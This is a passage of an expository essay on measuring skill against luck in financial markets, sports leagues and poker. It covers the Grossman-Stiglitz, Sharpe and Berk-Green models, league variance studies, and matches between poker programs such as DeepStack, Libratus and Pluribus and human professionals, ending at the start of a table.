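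When information costs money, a market can't stay in a state where the price reveals everything informed traders know, or in one where nobody gathers information. In the first case, each informed trader could do just as well by looking at the price, so they would all stop paying for information. In the second, the price would contain no information, so a single trader who paid for it could make a profit.

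Grossman and Stiglitz resolve the contradiction by adding noise. The supply of the risky asset varies at random, so uninformed traders who see a high price can't tell whether the news is good or the asset is scarce. The informed can then profit, on average by buying when the asset is too cheap and selling when it is too dear. More traders pay for the information until the advantage of having it just covers its cost. For the case where some traders are informed and others are not, the model gives a formula for how much the price leaves out:

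1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n.

Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the information, a measures how much traders dislike risk, c is the cost of the information, and n is the variance of the learnable part of the payoff divided by the variance of the unpredictable part. If the two parts have equal variance and ac is 0.05, the price leaves out about 10.5% of the variation in the information. Halving the cost reduces this to about 5.1%.

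The formula does not include the amount of noise in supply. More noise makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it, and in this model their extra trading exactly restores the accuracy of the price. Noise in supply limits what uninformed traders can learn, but it is the source of informed traders' profits. It therefore affects a superior competitor differently from noise in the payoff itself, which no one can predict.

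In the model, traders who buy nearly perfect information react to it so strongly that the price reveals almost all of it to everyone else. As the information approaches perfection, the proportion of traders who pay for it and the amount of trading both shrink towards zero. But Grossman and Stiglitz assume that every trader is too small to affect the price. A single trader who knew much more than everyone else could trade slowly, in small amounts, and keep more of the advantage.

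Fama accepted in 1991 that the extreme version of his efficient-market hypothesis is "surely false", because gathering information and trading on it both cost something. He thought a weaker version made more economic sense, in which prices reflect information up to the point where the profit from acting on a little more of it would not exceed the cost. A competitor with lower costs could therefore profit from mispricings too small for others to pursue.

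### The arithmetic of beating the market

Investors can all make money from shares when companies prosper, but share trading is much closer to zero-sum when they measure their returns against the whole market's. Sharpe showed why in *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), without assuming anything about market efficiency. He calls investors passive if they hold every share in proportion to its market value, and active otherwise.

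Suppose the market returns 10% in a year and passive investors own 40% of it. Before costs they earn exactly 10%, because they hold every asset in proportion to its market value. Active investors own the other 60%, so their average dollar must also earn 10%. Active management costs more because it requires research and extra trading. If active investors pay 1% and passive investors 0.1%, their average returns after costs are 9% and 9.9%. Holding the market is a bit like playing the equilibrium strategy in rock paper scissors, because both secure an average result without any knowledge of the other players.

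Some active investors can still beat the market, as Sharpe stresses, but only at the expense of other active investors. This limits a superior trader more as the trader's share of active money grows. A trader who manages 1% of all active money can beat the market by 20 percentage points before costs if the other active investors fall short by only 0.2 points on average, which they would hardly notice. For the same performance with 10% of the active money, the others would have to fall short by 2.2 points, and with half of it, by 20 points. Sharpe's arithmetic is therefore compatible with an extraordinary rate of return for a small firm, but not for one that has grown to a large part of the market.

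Sharpe noted an exception to this argument in a footnote. Real passive investors sometimes have to buy or sell, and active managers may then charge them for taking the other side of the trade. CFA Institute's *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025) goes further and argues that active management isn't zero-sum. If so, active managers as a group could earn money from passive investors, though everyone's gains and losses relative to the market would still sum to zero before costs.

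### Where a skilled manager's profit goes

Investors may gain nothing from choosing a skilled manager. Berk and Green (2004), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets*, explain how this can happen when everyone behaves sensibly. Managers differ in skill, which investors judge from past returns. Investors put money into any fund they expect to beat a passive alternative of equal risk. But a larger fund is harder to run well, because its trades move prices more and its manager has to spread the same ideas over more money.

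Suppose a manager can beat the benchmark by 6% before costs. The costs of active management rise with the amount managed, from almost nothing on a tiny sum to 3% on $100 million and 6% on $200 million. The manager therefore adds the most value by actively managing $100 million, and puts any further money into the benchmark. Investors pay a 1.5% fee on all the money, including the part in the benchmark.

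| Money in the fund | Actively managed | Gain over benchmark | Costs | Fee | Left for investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | $40 million | $2.40 million | $0.48 million | $0.60 million | $1.32 million (3.3%) |
| $100 million | $100 million | $6.00 million | $3.00 million | $1.50 million | $1.50 million (1.5%) |
| $200 million | $100 million | $6.00 million | $3.00 million | $3.00 million | 0 |
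| $300 million | $100 million | $6.00 million | $3.00 million | $4.50 million | −$1.50 million (−0.5%) |

While the fund is small, investors can expect to beat the benchmark, so they put in more money. They stop when the fund reaches $200 million, where their expected excess return is zero, and they would withdraw money if it were any larger. The manager still adds $3 million a year but receives all of it in fees, so the investors' returns alone show no sign of skill.

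Good results make the fund larger but leave its expected return above the benchmark at zero. In Berk and Green's formula for learning, with the values they chose to match American mutual funds, a new fund of this kind would have to beat its benchmark by about 6% in its first year for investors to raise their estimate of the manager's skill from 6% to 7%. Money would then flow in until investors again expected to do no better than the benchmark. The fund would grow by 36%, to about $272 million, and its expected fee income would rise to about $4.1 million.

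In this model, the value a manager adds grows with the square of skill. A manager who could beat the benchmark by 12% before costs would manage $200 million actively, attract $800 million in all and earn $12 million. That is four times as much as the manager in the table earns, because the more skilled manager runs more money and gets a higher return on it. If costs rose twice as fast, each manager would add half as much value.

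Berk and Green estimate that about 80% of managers have enough skill to earn back their fee on at least the first dollar they manage. They chose the model's settings to roughly match how long funds survive and how investors' money follows returns, so the estimate shows that widespread skill is compatible with those facts but does not measure skill directly. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model mishandles how investment returns push a fund away from its best size. That objection affects the growth figures above more than the table, which describes a fund at a single moment.

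### Efficient for whom

Some traders may be able to beat a market that others can't. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this explicit in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital. He calls an agent efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you can't systematically predict its errors. Its estimates can be badly wrong, as long as you can't predict whether they will be too high or too low.

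Yudkowsky's main analogy for a superintelligent AI's estimates is the short-term pricing of heavily traded shares. Shares in large companies do sometimes move 10% in a month, but an ordinary investor who claims to predict these moves reliably is almost certainly mistaken. Similarly, the AI's estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in a star might not be exact, but a human who believed it would be 10% too high should ask why the AI hadn't already corrected the error.

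Prices that are efficient relative to a household investor may still contain errors that a specialist can predict, such as the short-lived ones that Aït-Sahalia and colleagues found with their models. Fama allowed for this in 1970, writing that disagreement among investors does not make a market inefficient unless some of them can consistently make better evaluations of information than prices reflect. By his standard, the arrival of one such investor could therefore make a market inefficient even if the prices and the other traders stayed the same.

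Evidence that existing traders can't beat a market is only weak evidence that a trader with better data or methods couldn't. It shows that the remaining pricing errors are hard for existing traders to find, but it doesn't show how many there are. Some of the remaining price movement may be irreducible noise, which the newcomer couldn't predict either. The newcomer's trades would also push prices towards their correct values, so the profit would last only as long as new errors kept appearing.

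## What the records of leagues and players show

Skill is easier to measure in sport than in share trading, because every result is public and nobody has to estimate a normal return first. But a team's place in the league table still reflects both skill and luck. Researchers separate the two in several ways, and their answers depend on whether they measure luck in one game or over a whole season.

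### Splitting a league table into skill and luck

Suppose that all the teams in a league are equally good and a fair coin decides every game. One of them will still finish top. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a single game has a variance of 0.25, so by the square-root law a team's win rate over n games has a variance of 0.25/n. In a real league the teams also differ in ability, which spreads their win rates further. If luck favours neither the strong nor the weak, the variances add:

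observed variance = skill variance + luck variance.

The skill variance is the observed variance in the league table minus the luck variance from the coin-toss formula. Mauboussin used this method to place American sports on his line from luck to skill. *Randomness in Competitions* (Ben-Naim, Hengartner and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard deviations needed to apply it to Major League Baseball (MLB) and the National Football League (NFL).

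| League | Games per team | Standard deviation of win rates | Observed variance | Luck variance | Luck's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLB | 162 | 0.084 | 0.0071 | 0.0015 | 22% |
| NFL | 16 | 0.21 | 0.0441 | 0.0156 | 35% |

Luck accounts for more of the variance in football than in baseball only because football's season is a tenth as long. If the differences in ability between teams stayed the same, luck would account for 74% of the variance in baseball over a 16-game season and 5% in football over a 162-game season.

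A forecaster can also use these shares to judge how far to trust a team's record. A baseball team that wins 60% of its games is probably closer to a 58% team, because only about 78% of its lead over the average reflects ability. A football team that wins 12 of 16 games, or 75%, is probably closer to a 66% team. The coin-toss formula slightly overstates luck, because games between unequal teams are more predictable than coin tosses. Correcting for this lowers luck's share to about 21% in baseball and 31% in football.

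Gilbert and Wells object that the method doesn't account for the strength of each team's opponents. A team with a hard schedule wins less often and so looks less skilled. The NFL makes this worse by deliberately giving teams that finished high in one season some extra games against other high finishers in the next. This pushes win rates towards 50% and hides part of the difference in ability. The method also needs every competitor to play about the same number of games, which rules out most chess players and online gamers.

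Gilbert and Wells instead estimate each team's strength from the record of who beat whom, then compare the spread of strengths with how much a team's performance varies from game to game. By this measure, luck made up about 90% of the variation in performance in a single baseball game in 2015 and 2016. From 2015 to 2017 it made up 86–88% in the National Hockey League (NHL), 68–76% in the National Basketball Association (NBA) and 62–75% in the NFL. Football is now at the skilful end of the list rather than the lucky end because this measure, unlike the previous one, does not depend on the length of the season.

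The variance method still works well for leagues in which every team plays every other equally often. Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, applied a version of it to 1,503 seasons of 198 such leagues in basketball, volleyball, soccer and handball. They calculated how far luck alone would spread the final points, allowing for draws and home advantage, and used simulated seasons to judge whether the real spread was larger. It was larger in every basketball season, but about 7% of soccer seasons and 18% of handball seasons were indistinguishable from what luck alone would produce among equally skilled teams.

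Differences in scoring may explain why luck matters more in soccer than in basketball. A soccer match averages only 2.62 goals, so one lucky goal can decide it, while a basketball game has many scoring chances.

Aoki and colleagues also removed teams one at a time, starting with the one furthest from the average, until the results among the remaining teams looked random. In the top Spanish soccer league, they had to remove about three of the 20 teams. Real Madrid was among them in all ten seasons and Barcelona in nine. In the NBA, they had to remove between 17 and 25 of the 30 teams. The remaining teams may not be equal, because the test is less able to detect real differences when there are fewer games. But the Spanish results show that a league can have two teams that are consistently better than the rest and many others that are hard to tell apart from one season's results.

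### Betting odds as a benchmark

A season gives only a rough idea of each team's strength, but bookmakers publish estimates of each team's chances before every game. *How Often Does the Best Team Win?* (Lopez, Matthews and Baumer, 2017) uses these estimates to compare the four big North American leagues across about 55,000 games from 2006 to 2016.

Betting odds need a small correction before they can serve as probabilities. In one example, a bettor had to stake $127 on the Chicago Cubs to win $100, which breaks even if the Cubs win 55.9% of the time. A $100 bet on the Arizona Diamondbacks would win $117, which breaks even at 46.1%. The two figures add to 102% because the bookmaker keeps a margin. Dividing each by 1.02 gives the Cubs a 54.8% chance and the Diamondbacks 45.2%.

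Lopez and colleagues first checked whether such probabilities were accurate. They grouped games by their odds, compared predicted with actual wins in each group, and found no evidence of bias in any of the four sports. They then estimated each team's strength in each week, allowing for home advantage, and simulated games between randomly chosen pairs of teams. The first column of figures below gives the better team's chance of winning in the median pairing on neutral ground. The other two are calculated from it, assuming the chance stays the same throughout a series.

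| League | Better team wins one game | Better team wins a best-of-seven series | Series length for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBA | 67% | 83% | 23 games |
| NFL | 64% | 78% | 33 games |
| NHL | 57% | 65% | about 137 games |
| MLB | 56% | 63% | about 187 games |

A best-of-seven series therefore helps the better team much less in baseball than in basketball. A team with a 55% chance of winning each game has a 0.55⁴, or 9.2%, chance of winning the series in four games. Its chances of winning in five, six and seven games are 16.5%, 18.5% and 16.7%, for a total of 61%. Playing a series instead of a single game raises this team's chance of winning by only six percentage points.

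A baseball series would need about 63 games to give the better team the same 83% chance of winning that the better basketball team has. Lopez and colleagues got a similar answer by simulating complete playoffs. They found that baseball would need a 16-team tournament with rounds of about 75 games each to reward the best teams as reliably as the NBA playoffs do.

Even a much stronger team can lose. The strongest team in the estimates, the 2007 New England Patriots, had about an 87% chance of beating an average NFL team on neutral ground. The Patriots won all 16 of their regular-season games and then lost the Super Bowl.

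The estimates also show that a team's strength changes over time. From one season to the next, teams lost between 31% (NFL) and 46% (NHL) of their distance from the league average, even though the method had already removed most of the luck in their results. Lopez and colleagues think one reason is the draft, in which weak teams get an early choice of new players. A champion's decline is therefore partly a real loss of strength, and treating all of it as luck running out would underestimate how skilled the team had been.

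Bookmakers' odds are hard to improve on. Lopez and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Manner in which adding a statistical model to the odds only occasionally gave better forecasts than the odds alone. Yet the odds leave most of the uncertainty about results. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, so lower is better. Giving every team a 50% chance scores 0.25. In the games that Lopez and colleagues checked, the odds scored 0.194 in the NBA and 0.226 in the NFL, but 0.242 in the NHL and 0.241 in baseball, only slightly better than 0.25.

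The rest may not all be irreducible noise. Lopez and colleagues treat the odds as the true probabilities, but their test can't establish that they are. Suppose bookmakers give the favourite a 55% chance in each of a thousand games, and the favourites win 550 of them. The odds would pass the test, but a better forecaster might be able to divide the games into 500 in which the favourite really had a 65% chance and 500 in which it had 45%. Betting on the favourites in the first group at odds that imply 55% would earn 18 cents per dollar staked on average, before the bookmaker's margin. The test can therefore rule out simple, repeated mistakes in how bookmakers use their information, but it can't measure how much a competitor with better information or models could add.

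### How often the best team finishes first

Ben-Naim and colleagues measured how common upsets were in the same leagues. They reconstructed the standings for each day of the season and counted how often the lower-placed team won. It won 44% of about 163,000 baseball games played over a century. The figure was 41% in the NHL and 37% in both the NFL and the NBA, close to what the betting odds imply.

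They then simulated whole seasons in which one team was the best and the weaker side's chance of winning each game equaled the observed upset rate. The best team finished with the best record in 31% of baseball seasons, 30% of NFL seasons, 32% of NHL seasons and 45% of NBA seasons. Baseball's long season makes up for its unpredictable games, so the best team finishes first about as often as in football. They roughly estimate that the number of teams with a realistic chance of finishing first grows as the square root of the size of the league, so a league of 25 would have about five. The number of games needed to ensure that the best team finishes first grows as the cube of the number of teams, so a league twice as large would need eight times as many games.

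A knockout tournament takes far fewer games than a league and is much less reliable at identifying the best team. With 16 teams and an upset rate of 40%, the best team has a 60% chance of winning each of the four games it needs, so it takes the title only 13% of the time. The weakest team wins 2.6% of the time. In American college basketball, where a committee ranks the teams in each quarter of the draw, all four top-ranked teams had reached the last four together only once, in 2008.

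These results describe leagues of fairly close rivals, and the model behind them fails for an outstanding team. As Ben-Naim and colleagues acknowledge, it gives the weaker side the same chance of winning whatever the difference in strength. If that were literally true, even a perfect baseball team could win no more than 56% of its games at the measured upset rate, but the best team in a typical year wins about 61%.

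Jerdee and Newman built their formula to test whether there is some other ceiling. They estimated α, the share of contests that a coin toss decides, from records of Scrabble, NBA basketball, online chess, men's tennis, international soccer and a fighting video game. In general, they found no strong evidence that α was above zero. Upsets were common, but differences in strength were small enough to explain them. In the soccer data, for example, the estimated chance of winning rose slowly with the difference in strength but came close to 100% for the largest differences.

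Jerdee and Newman also measured "depth of competition", the number of skill levels that separate a typical pair of opponents. One level is a gap at which the better player wins 73% of the time. Depth ranged from 0.7 levels in Scrabble to 1.8 in the video game, with the NBA at 1.0. Groups of animals competing for dominance were far more unequal, with about 26 levels among captive mice and 100 among hyenas. Jerdee and Newman suspect that sports have low depth because people prefer to play and watch even matches.

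That preference weakens the evidence against a ceiling. When nearly all matches are close, a model with a lot of pure luck fits the results about as well as a model with small differences in skill, so the estimates of α for sports and games are uncertain. A far superior newcomer, five levels above an opponent, would win 99.3% of contests if α were zero but just under 90% if it were 0.2. League records contain too few mismatches of that size to determine which is right.

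### The paradox of skill

The variance method shows why luck matters more as competitors become more equal. In the baseball example, skill gives win rates a standard deviation of 0.074. If better coaching and recruitment halved that spread, luck's share of the variance would rise from 22% to 53%, even though the amount of luck had not changed and every team might be playing better than before. Gould's explanation for the disappearance of the .400 hitter works the same way.

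Chess has no dice or hidden cards, yet when Gilbert and Wells applied their single-game measure to about 65,000 games between leading players, they found that 64% of the variation in performance was luck, in their sense of fluctuation around a player's usual level. The figure for professional Go players was 59%. Top-level chess therefore looks about as lucky as a game in the NFL or the NBA. In *Skill vs. Chance Quantification and Relative Ranking for Popular Card & Board Games*, Banerjee, Maitra and colleagues (2024) had similar difficulty predicting results in an elite chess tournament. Neither the players' ratings nor their results from the year before had a statistically significant effect, though with so few players only a very strong effect could have been detected.

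However, even when the spread of results is narrow, competitors may differ a lot in particular skills. *Contact, Power, and Balls in Play* (2026) splits a baseball player's batting average into how often the player makes contact with the ball and how often that contact leads to a hit. In 2025, batters who were better at one tended to be worse at the other. This made the variance of batting averages (on a logarithmic scale) 39% smaller than it would have been if the two abilities were unrelated.

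The same analysis found that luck affects some of these skills much more than others. Removing the variance expected from chance reduced the differences between batters by 66% for how often balls hit into the field of play became hits, but by only 21% for home-run rates. A team looking for better hitters would learn more from a season's home runs than from batting averages.

A competitor far outside the human range would widen the spread again, but how often it won would depend on where the existing luck comes from. In chess, much of what Gilbert and Wells count as luck is variation in how well people play on the day. A stronger player can play more consistently and take advantage of an opponent's inconsistency. Chess programs did both, and the best humans now have almost no chance against them, although matches between top humans remain unpredictable.

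A shuffled deck is different, because no player can improve the cards. Baseball probably lies somewhere in between. Lopez and colleagues estimated that the strongest baseball team had only about a 62% chance of beating an average opponent, so the records can't show what a much better team would achieve. A baseball team as dominant as the 2007 Patriots would win about 141 of its 162 games. The league studies don't rule out such a team, but they contain no example of one.

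### Tournament poker

American courts have often had to decide whether poker is a game of skill or chance, which prompted economists to study the results of large numbers of players. In *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, Levitt and Miles (2011) used data from the 2010 World Series of Poker, a summer of tournaments in Las Vegas with entry fees between $1,000 and $50,000. That was the first year the organisers released the names of everyone who entered, including the losers.

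Before looking at the results, Levitt and Miles used published rankings, lists of past winners and the previous year's prize money to identify 720 skilled players among the 32,496 entrants. These players earned an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, or more than $1,200 per tournament. The other entrants lost an average of 15.6%, or more than $400 per tournament.

Choosing the players in advance makes this good evidence, since luck in 2010 couldn't have affected the choice. The size of the gap is less certain, because one tournament, the Main Event, accounted for 36% of the money staked and paid its winner nearly $9 million. Without the Main Event, the skilled players' return falls to 9.8%, against a loss of 13.8% for the others. These figures are calculated after deducting the venue's share of the entry fees, which averaged 7.5%, so an average player would lose money even in a game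 of pure luck.

The skilled players were only 12% more likely than the average entrant to win any prize, and 19% more likely to reach the final table. About 90% of entrants in a typical tournament win nothing, and because of noise a skilled player still won nothing roughly eight or nine times in ten. The skilled players' average gain was nevertheless large. Their advantage in money was much larger than their advantage in how often they won a prize, because prizes rise steeply for the last few survivors.

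Croson, Fishman and Pope compared poker with golf by following players who finished in the top 18 of major tournaments. They found that skill differed about as much among the poker players as among the golfers, according to *Beyond Chance?* (Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder, 2015). Levitt and Miles point out that the study had no record of players who went out early. Players who take big risks often lose quickly, but those who reach the last 18 tend to have more chips than the others. They would look skilled in these data even if the risks brought no gain on average.

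### Persistence online

Potter van Loon and colleagues bought records of 77 million hands of online no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular form of poker. More than 600,000 players played these hands for real money between October 2009 and September 2010. If poker were pure chance, a player's results in the first six months would not help to predict their results in the next six.

They ranked the 36,570 players who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first half of the year and divided them into ten equal groups. In the second half, the top group won 5.1 big blinds per 100 hands and the bottom group lost 5.9, before the site's commission and with every hand weighted equally. Skill clearly persisted, but the correlation between individual players' ranks in the two periods was at most about 0.1, so the ranking predicted the results of a group of thousands much better than those of any one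 player.

The results are very different if every player counts equally. Even the top group then lost an average of 23.0 bb/100 in the second half, and the bottom group lost 42.5. Many people play a few hands, lose and stop, while those who start by winning tend to continue, so later hands never dilute the heavy losses in short records. The top group did better by both measures, but the average per hand is the better guide to a regular player's edge.

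Commission took much of that edge. Winnings and losses cancel out before commission, so the 6.6 bb/100 that players lost as a group all went to the site, more than the top group's advantage of 5.1. Some players in the top group paid less, because commission is smaller relative to the bets in high-stakes games and sites return part of it to regular customers. Still, only 32% of all players made a profit, and 37.5% would have without commission.

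Potter van Loon and colleagues conclude from simulations that skill outweighs chance over 1,500 or more hands. Players usually ask for much longer records. *Playing the Player* (2025), which describes a trial of an adaptive poker program, reports swings of up to 18 big blinds per 100 hands within stretches of 10,000 hands and recommends 50,000 to 200,000 hands for a reliable measurement.

These figures are compatible because they concern different comparisons. The simulations describe a population that includes many very weak players, whereas a professional usually wants to measure a small advantage over competent opponents. Suppose that a player's result over 100 hands has a standard deviation of 80 big blinds (bb). After 1,500 hands the standard error is about 21 bb/100, which is small enough to identify a terrible player but far too large to detect an edge of 5 bb/100. The player would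 need about 100,000 hands for that edge to be two standard errors above zero. On the same assumption, the program's trial of 64,000 hands would have a standard error of about 3 bb/100, so the paper's stated accuracy of about 2 bb/100 looks optimistic unless results in its games varied unusually little.

The paradox of skill appears in poker too. Potter van Loon and colleagues cite Siler, who found in 2010 that online players differed less in style and results as the stakes rose.

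### Poker and chess on one scale

Ratings allow a direct comparison between games. The Elo system used in chess turns the difference between two players' ratings into a chance of winning, so ratings spread out when skill has a large effect on results and bunch together when it has little. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler use this spread to compare poker and other games with half-random chess.

The coin flips in half-random chess narrow the spread of ratings. A chess player who normally beats an opponent 75% of the time has a rating advantage of about 191 points. When a coin decides half the games, the same player wins 62.5% of them, and the advantage shrinks to about 89 points. Poker's place below half-random chess agrees with the tournament records, in which skilled players rarely won but won more often than others.

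Banerjee and colleagues tested for skill differently, by measuring how much players' win rates improve with experience. They ranked chess first and Teen Patti, an Indian card game similar to poker, last, with rummy and the dice game Ludo between them. Much of their data came from a gaming company with a commercial interest in whether the law counts its games as games of skill. Their test would also give a low score to a game that people learn quickly, even if the best players won every time.

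Both rankings also depend on what counts as one game. If a rated poker match consisted of 100,000 hands instead of a single tournament or a short session, the better player would nearly always win, and poker's ratings would spread out much further without any change in the players or the rules.

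## Matches between poker programs and human professionals

Since 2015, several research teams have arranged matches between poker programs and professional players. Unlike researchers who rely on league tables or online databases, these teams could choose the opponents, fix the stakes and keep every hidden card for later analysis. The results are some of the cleanest measurements of how much a better player wins from strong opponents in a game with a lot of chance.

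All of the matches used no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and five shared cards appear in stages. In each of four betting rounds, players may bet any amount up to their whole stack of chips. Most of the early matches were between two players, which is called heads-up poker. Stacks went back to their starting size after every hand, so the organisers could treat each hand as a separate trial.

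The humans won at first. In 2015 a program called Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands. Citing that match, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) warn in *DeepStack* that 80,000 hands may not be enough to show which side is better, even when the difference in skill is considerable.

### How the programs learned to play

Two-player no-limit hold'em has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many for any program to work out a move for each. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, who built the programs Libratus and Pluribus, first shrank the game by treating similar hands as the same and similar bets, such as $100 and $101, as the same.

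The program then plays this smaller game against itself, starting with random moves. After each hand, it compares what it earned with what other moves would have earned. If its current mix of moves earns 3 chips on average in some situation, and raising would have earned 5, it adds 2 to a running total called the regret for not raising. The program then chooses moves with high regret more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, its average strategy over these hands approaches an equilibrium.

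During a match, the program refines this rough plan by recalculating for the current situation. Brown and Sandholm explain that Pluribus works out how it would act with every hand it could be holding, and only then plays the hand it has. A player who bets only with the best cards reveals their strength by betting, and this calculation prevents that. DeepStack, built by researchers in Alberta and Prague, recalculates at every decision without storing a complete plan. It uses a neural network to estimate the value of later positions.

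This level of skill soon became cheap to achieve. According to *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026), Libratus took more than 15 million processor-core hours of computing. Two years after Libratus, Pluribus needed 12,400 core hours to prepare for six-player poker, which Brown and Sandholm estimated would cost about $144.

### Taking luck out of the results

The organisers of a poker match can estimate much of the luck in it. If a program wins a large pot because the last card completes its flush, they know how likely that card was and roughly how much it was worth. AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool) uses this information to adjust the score for luck.

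Suppose the last card is about to be dealt. The program estimates that its position will be worth +60 big blinds if the card is a heart, which has a one in five chance, and −10 otherwise, for an average of 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × (−10) = +4. If a heart comes and the program goes on to win 70 big blinds, AIVAT subtracts the estimated 60 and adds the average of 4, so the hand counts as a win of 14. If another card comes and the program loses 10, AIVAT cancels the estimated loss of 10 and adds the same 4, so the hand counts as a win of 4.

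The correction favours neither side because it is −56 one time in five and +14 the other four times, which averages zero. The average would still be zero if the estimates were wrong. For example, if the program had valued the heart at +30 instead of +60, the corrections would be −32 and +8, which also average zero. Bad estimates leave more luck in the score but do not bias it towards either side.

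The same correction works for the program's own random choices. If its strategy is to bluff three times in ten, whether it bluffs in a particular hand is like a dice roll with known odds. AIVAT can also average over the cards the program might have held. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026) points out that the other players could not see those cards and would have acted identically, so analysts can score the hand for each set of cards the program might have held. The method works backward from the end of the hand, making a correction at each point where the odds are known. It cannot correct for the human's decisions, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

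*AIVAT* (2016), which introduced the method, proves that it is unbiased and reports that it cuts the standard deviation by a factor of three. By the square-root law, a match then needs only about a ninth as many hands for the same precision. The cut is larger when the estimates are more accurate. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) found a cut of 68% for a small program playing a million hands against itself, while DeepStack's better estimates gave a cut of 85%.

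### DeepStack against 33 professionals

The International Federation of Poker recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play DeepStack online in November and December 2016. Each had four weeks to play 3,000 two-player hands, and the top three finishers won prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. Eleven completed all 3,000. Across all 44,852 hands played, DeepStack's raw winnings were 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 22. With the variance-reduction method AIVAT, the estimate was 48.6, plus or minus 4. Without AIVAT, the match would have needed about 1.4 million hands to reach that precision.

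A single player's chip total can be misleading. Martin Sturc finished 51.5 bb/100 ahead of the program, a profit of more than 1,500 big blinds. After correcting for luck, Moravčík and colleagues estimated that he had been losing by 7.0 bb/100, plus or minus 11.9. Two more of the eleven finishers ended ahead in chips, but after the AIVAT correction, DeepStack had outplayed both by statistically significant margins. So three of the eleven professionals beat a much stronger opponent over 3,000 hands, mostly or entirely through luck.

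The overall margin is precise, but it describes a mixed group of opponents. Brown and Sandholm note that these professionals did not specialise in the two-player game. The organisers accepted people who described themselves as professional players, and those who fell behind had none of their own money at risk. Two thirds of the players stopped early. The eleven who finished lost 39.4 bb/100 on average, with individual losses ranging from 7.0 to 100.9. The four best lost between 7 and 17, though selecting them by their results makes them look somewhat stronger than they were.

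### Libratus against four specialists

Libratus faced stronger opposition in January 2017. Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em, played 120,000 hands against it over 20 days. They shared a $200,000 prize pool. Each was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest depended on how much better each did than the worst of the four.

Libratus won by 14.7 bb/100 and beat each of the four professionals individually. Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, so a result this good would occur about once in 5,000 matches if the program had no edge. That p-value corresponds to a standard error of about 4 bb/100. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which is only roughly true because both sides changed their play during the match.

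The paper gives Libratus's margin of victory as 147 thousandths of a big blind per game, where a game is one hand. That is 0.147 big blinds per hand, or about 17,600 over the whole match. Some press reports gave the margin as 14.7 big blinds per game, which is a hundred times too high. A player who folds every hand of heads-up poker loses only 0.75 big blinds per hand, so a loss of 14.7 per hand would be about 20 times what that player loses.

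*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints a 2023 interview in which Brown recalled that the organisers gave the specialists a record every evening of all the cards the program had held that day. In an ordinary game, a player sees an opponent's cards in perhaps a third of hands. Each night, Libratus picked three bet sizes that the humans had used often and for which its plan was too coarse, calculated proper responses, and added them to its plan by morning. The humans' search for weaknesses thus helped determine which parts of the plan were improved.

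The program also made much larger bets than good players usually made. Professionals usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, and occasionally one and a half times the pot. Brown described Libratus betting about $10,000 into pots of $100 or $200, while an opponent with the second-best possible hand thought for five minutes. Professionals had associated such "overbets" with bad players who bet everything for no reason. After the match, overbets became much more common in high-stakes games.

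Brown concluded that people in poker had come to see a much higher ceiling on skill than before. As one of the program's inventors he is not a neutral judge, but the results support him. The best program lost by 9.1 bb/100 in 2015 and won by 14.7 less than two years later, with the same rules and the same amount of luck in the cards. A better player could therefore win at least 14.7 bb/100 from specialists who were among the best in the world at this form of poker, and whose skill had looked like a rough guide to how well anyone could play.

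### Pluribus at a table of six

In 2019 Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in the six-player game, the most popular form of no-limit hold'em. In one experiment the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. The organisers chose each day's five from a group of 13, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker. The professionals divided $50,000 according to their results.

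Pluribus won 4.8 bb/100 after the AIVAT correction, with a standard error of 2.5. If it had no edge, the probability of it doing at least this well would be 2.8% (a one-tailed test). The two-sided 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 9.7, so the match is fair evidence that Pluribus had an edge but only a rough guide to its size. Even a few hands could move the estimate. Brown and Sandholm (2019) report in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that they left 13 extra hands out of the analysis, which would have raised the win rate to 5.1.

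AIVAT cut the variance of these results about ninefold, and the standard error about threefold. Without it, the standard error after 10,000 hands would have been near 7.5 bb/100, larger than the edge itself. To put an edge of 4.8 two standard errors above zero, the standard error must fall to 2.4, which takes

10,000 × (7.5 / 2.4)² ≈ 98,000 hands.

The professionals played about 180 hands an hour, usually for four hours a day, so the match would have lasted about 136 days instead of 12.

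In the other experiment, one human played against five copies of Pluribus. The copies could not work together against the human, because the program does not adapt to its opponents and has no information about who they are. Chris Ferguson, who won the World Series of Poker Main Event in 2000, and Darren Elias, who holds four World Poker Tour titles, played 5,000 hands each. To further reduce the effect of luck, Brown and Sandholm replayed every deal with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's. Together the two men lost 3.2 bb/100, with a standard error of 1.5.

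Facebook AI (2019), where Brown then worked, added a third player after the paper was finished. Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the best six-player cash-game player in the world, lost 0.5 bb/100 over 5,000 hands, with a standard error of 1.0. His result lowers the three players' average loss to 2.3 bb/100, with a standard error of about 1. That average still suggests the program had an edge, but Loeliger's own result is compatible with no edge.

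### In what sense the margins are small

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Program's margin (bb/100) | Standard error | Cost of always folding (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
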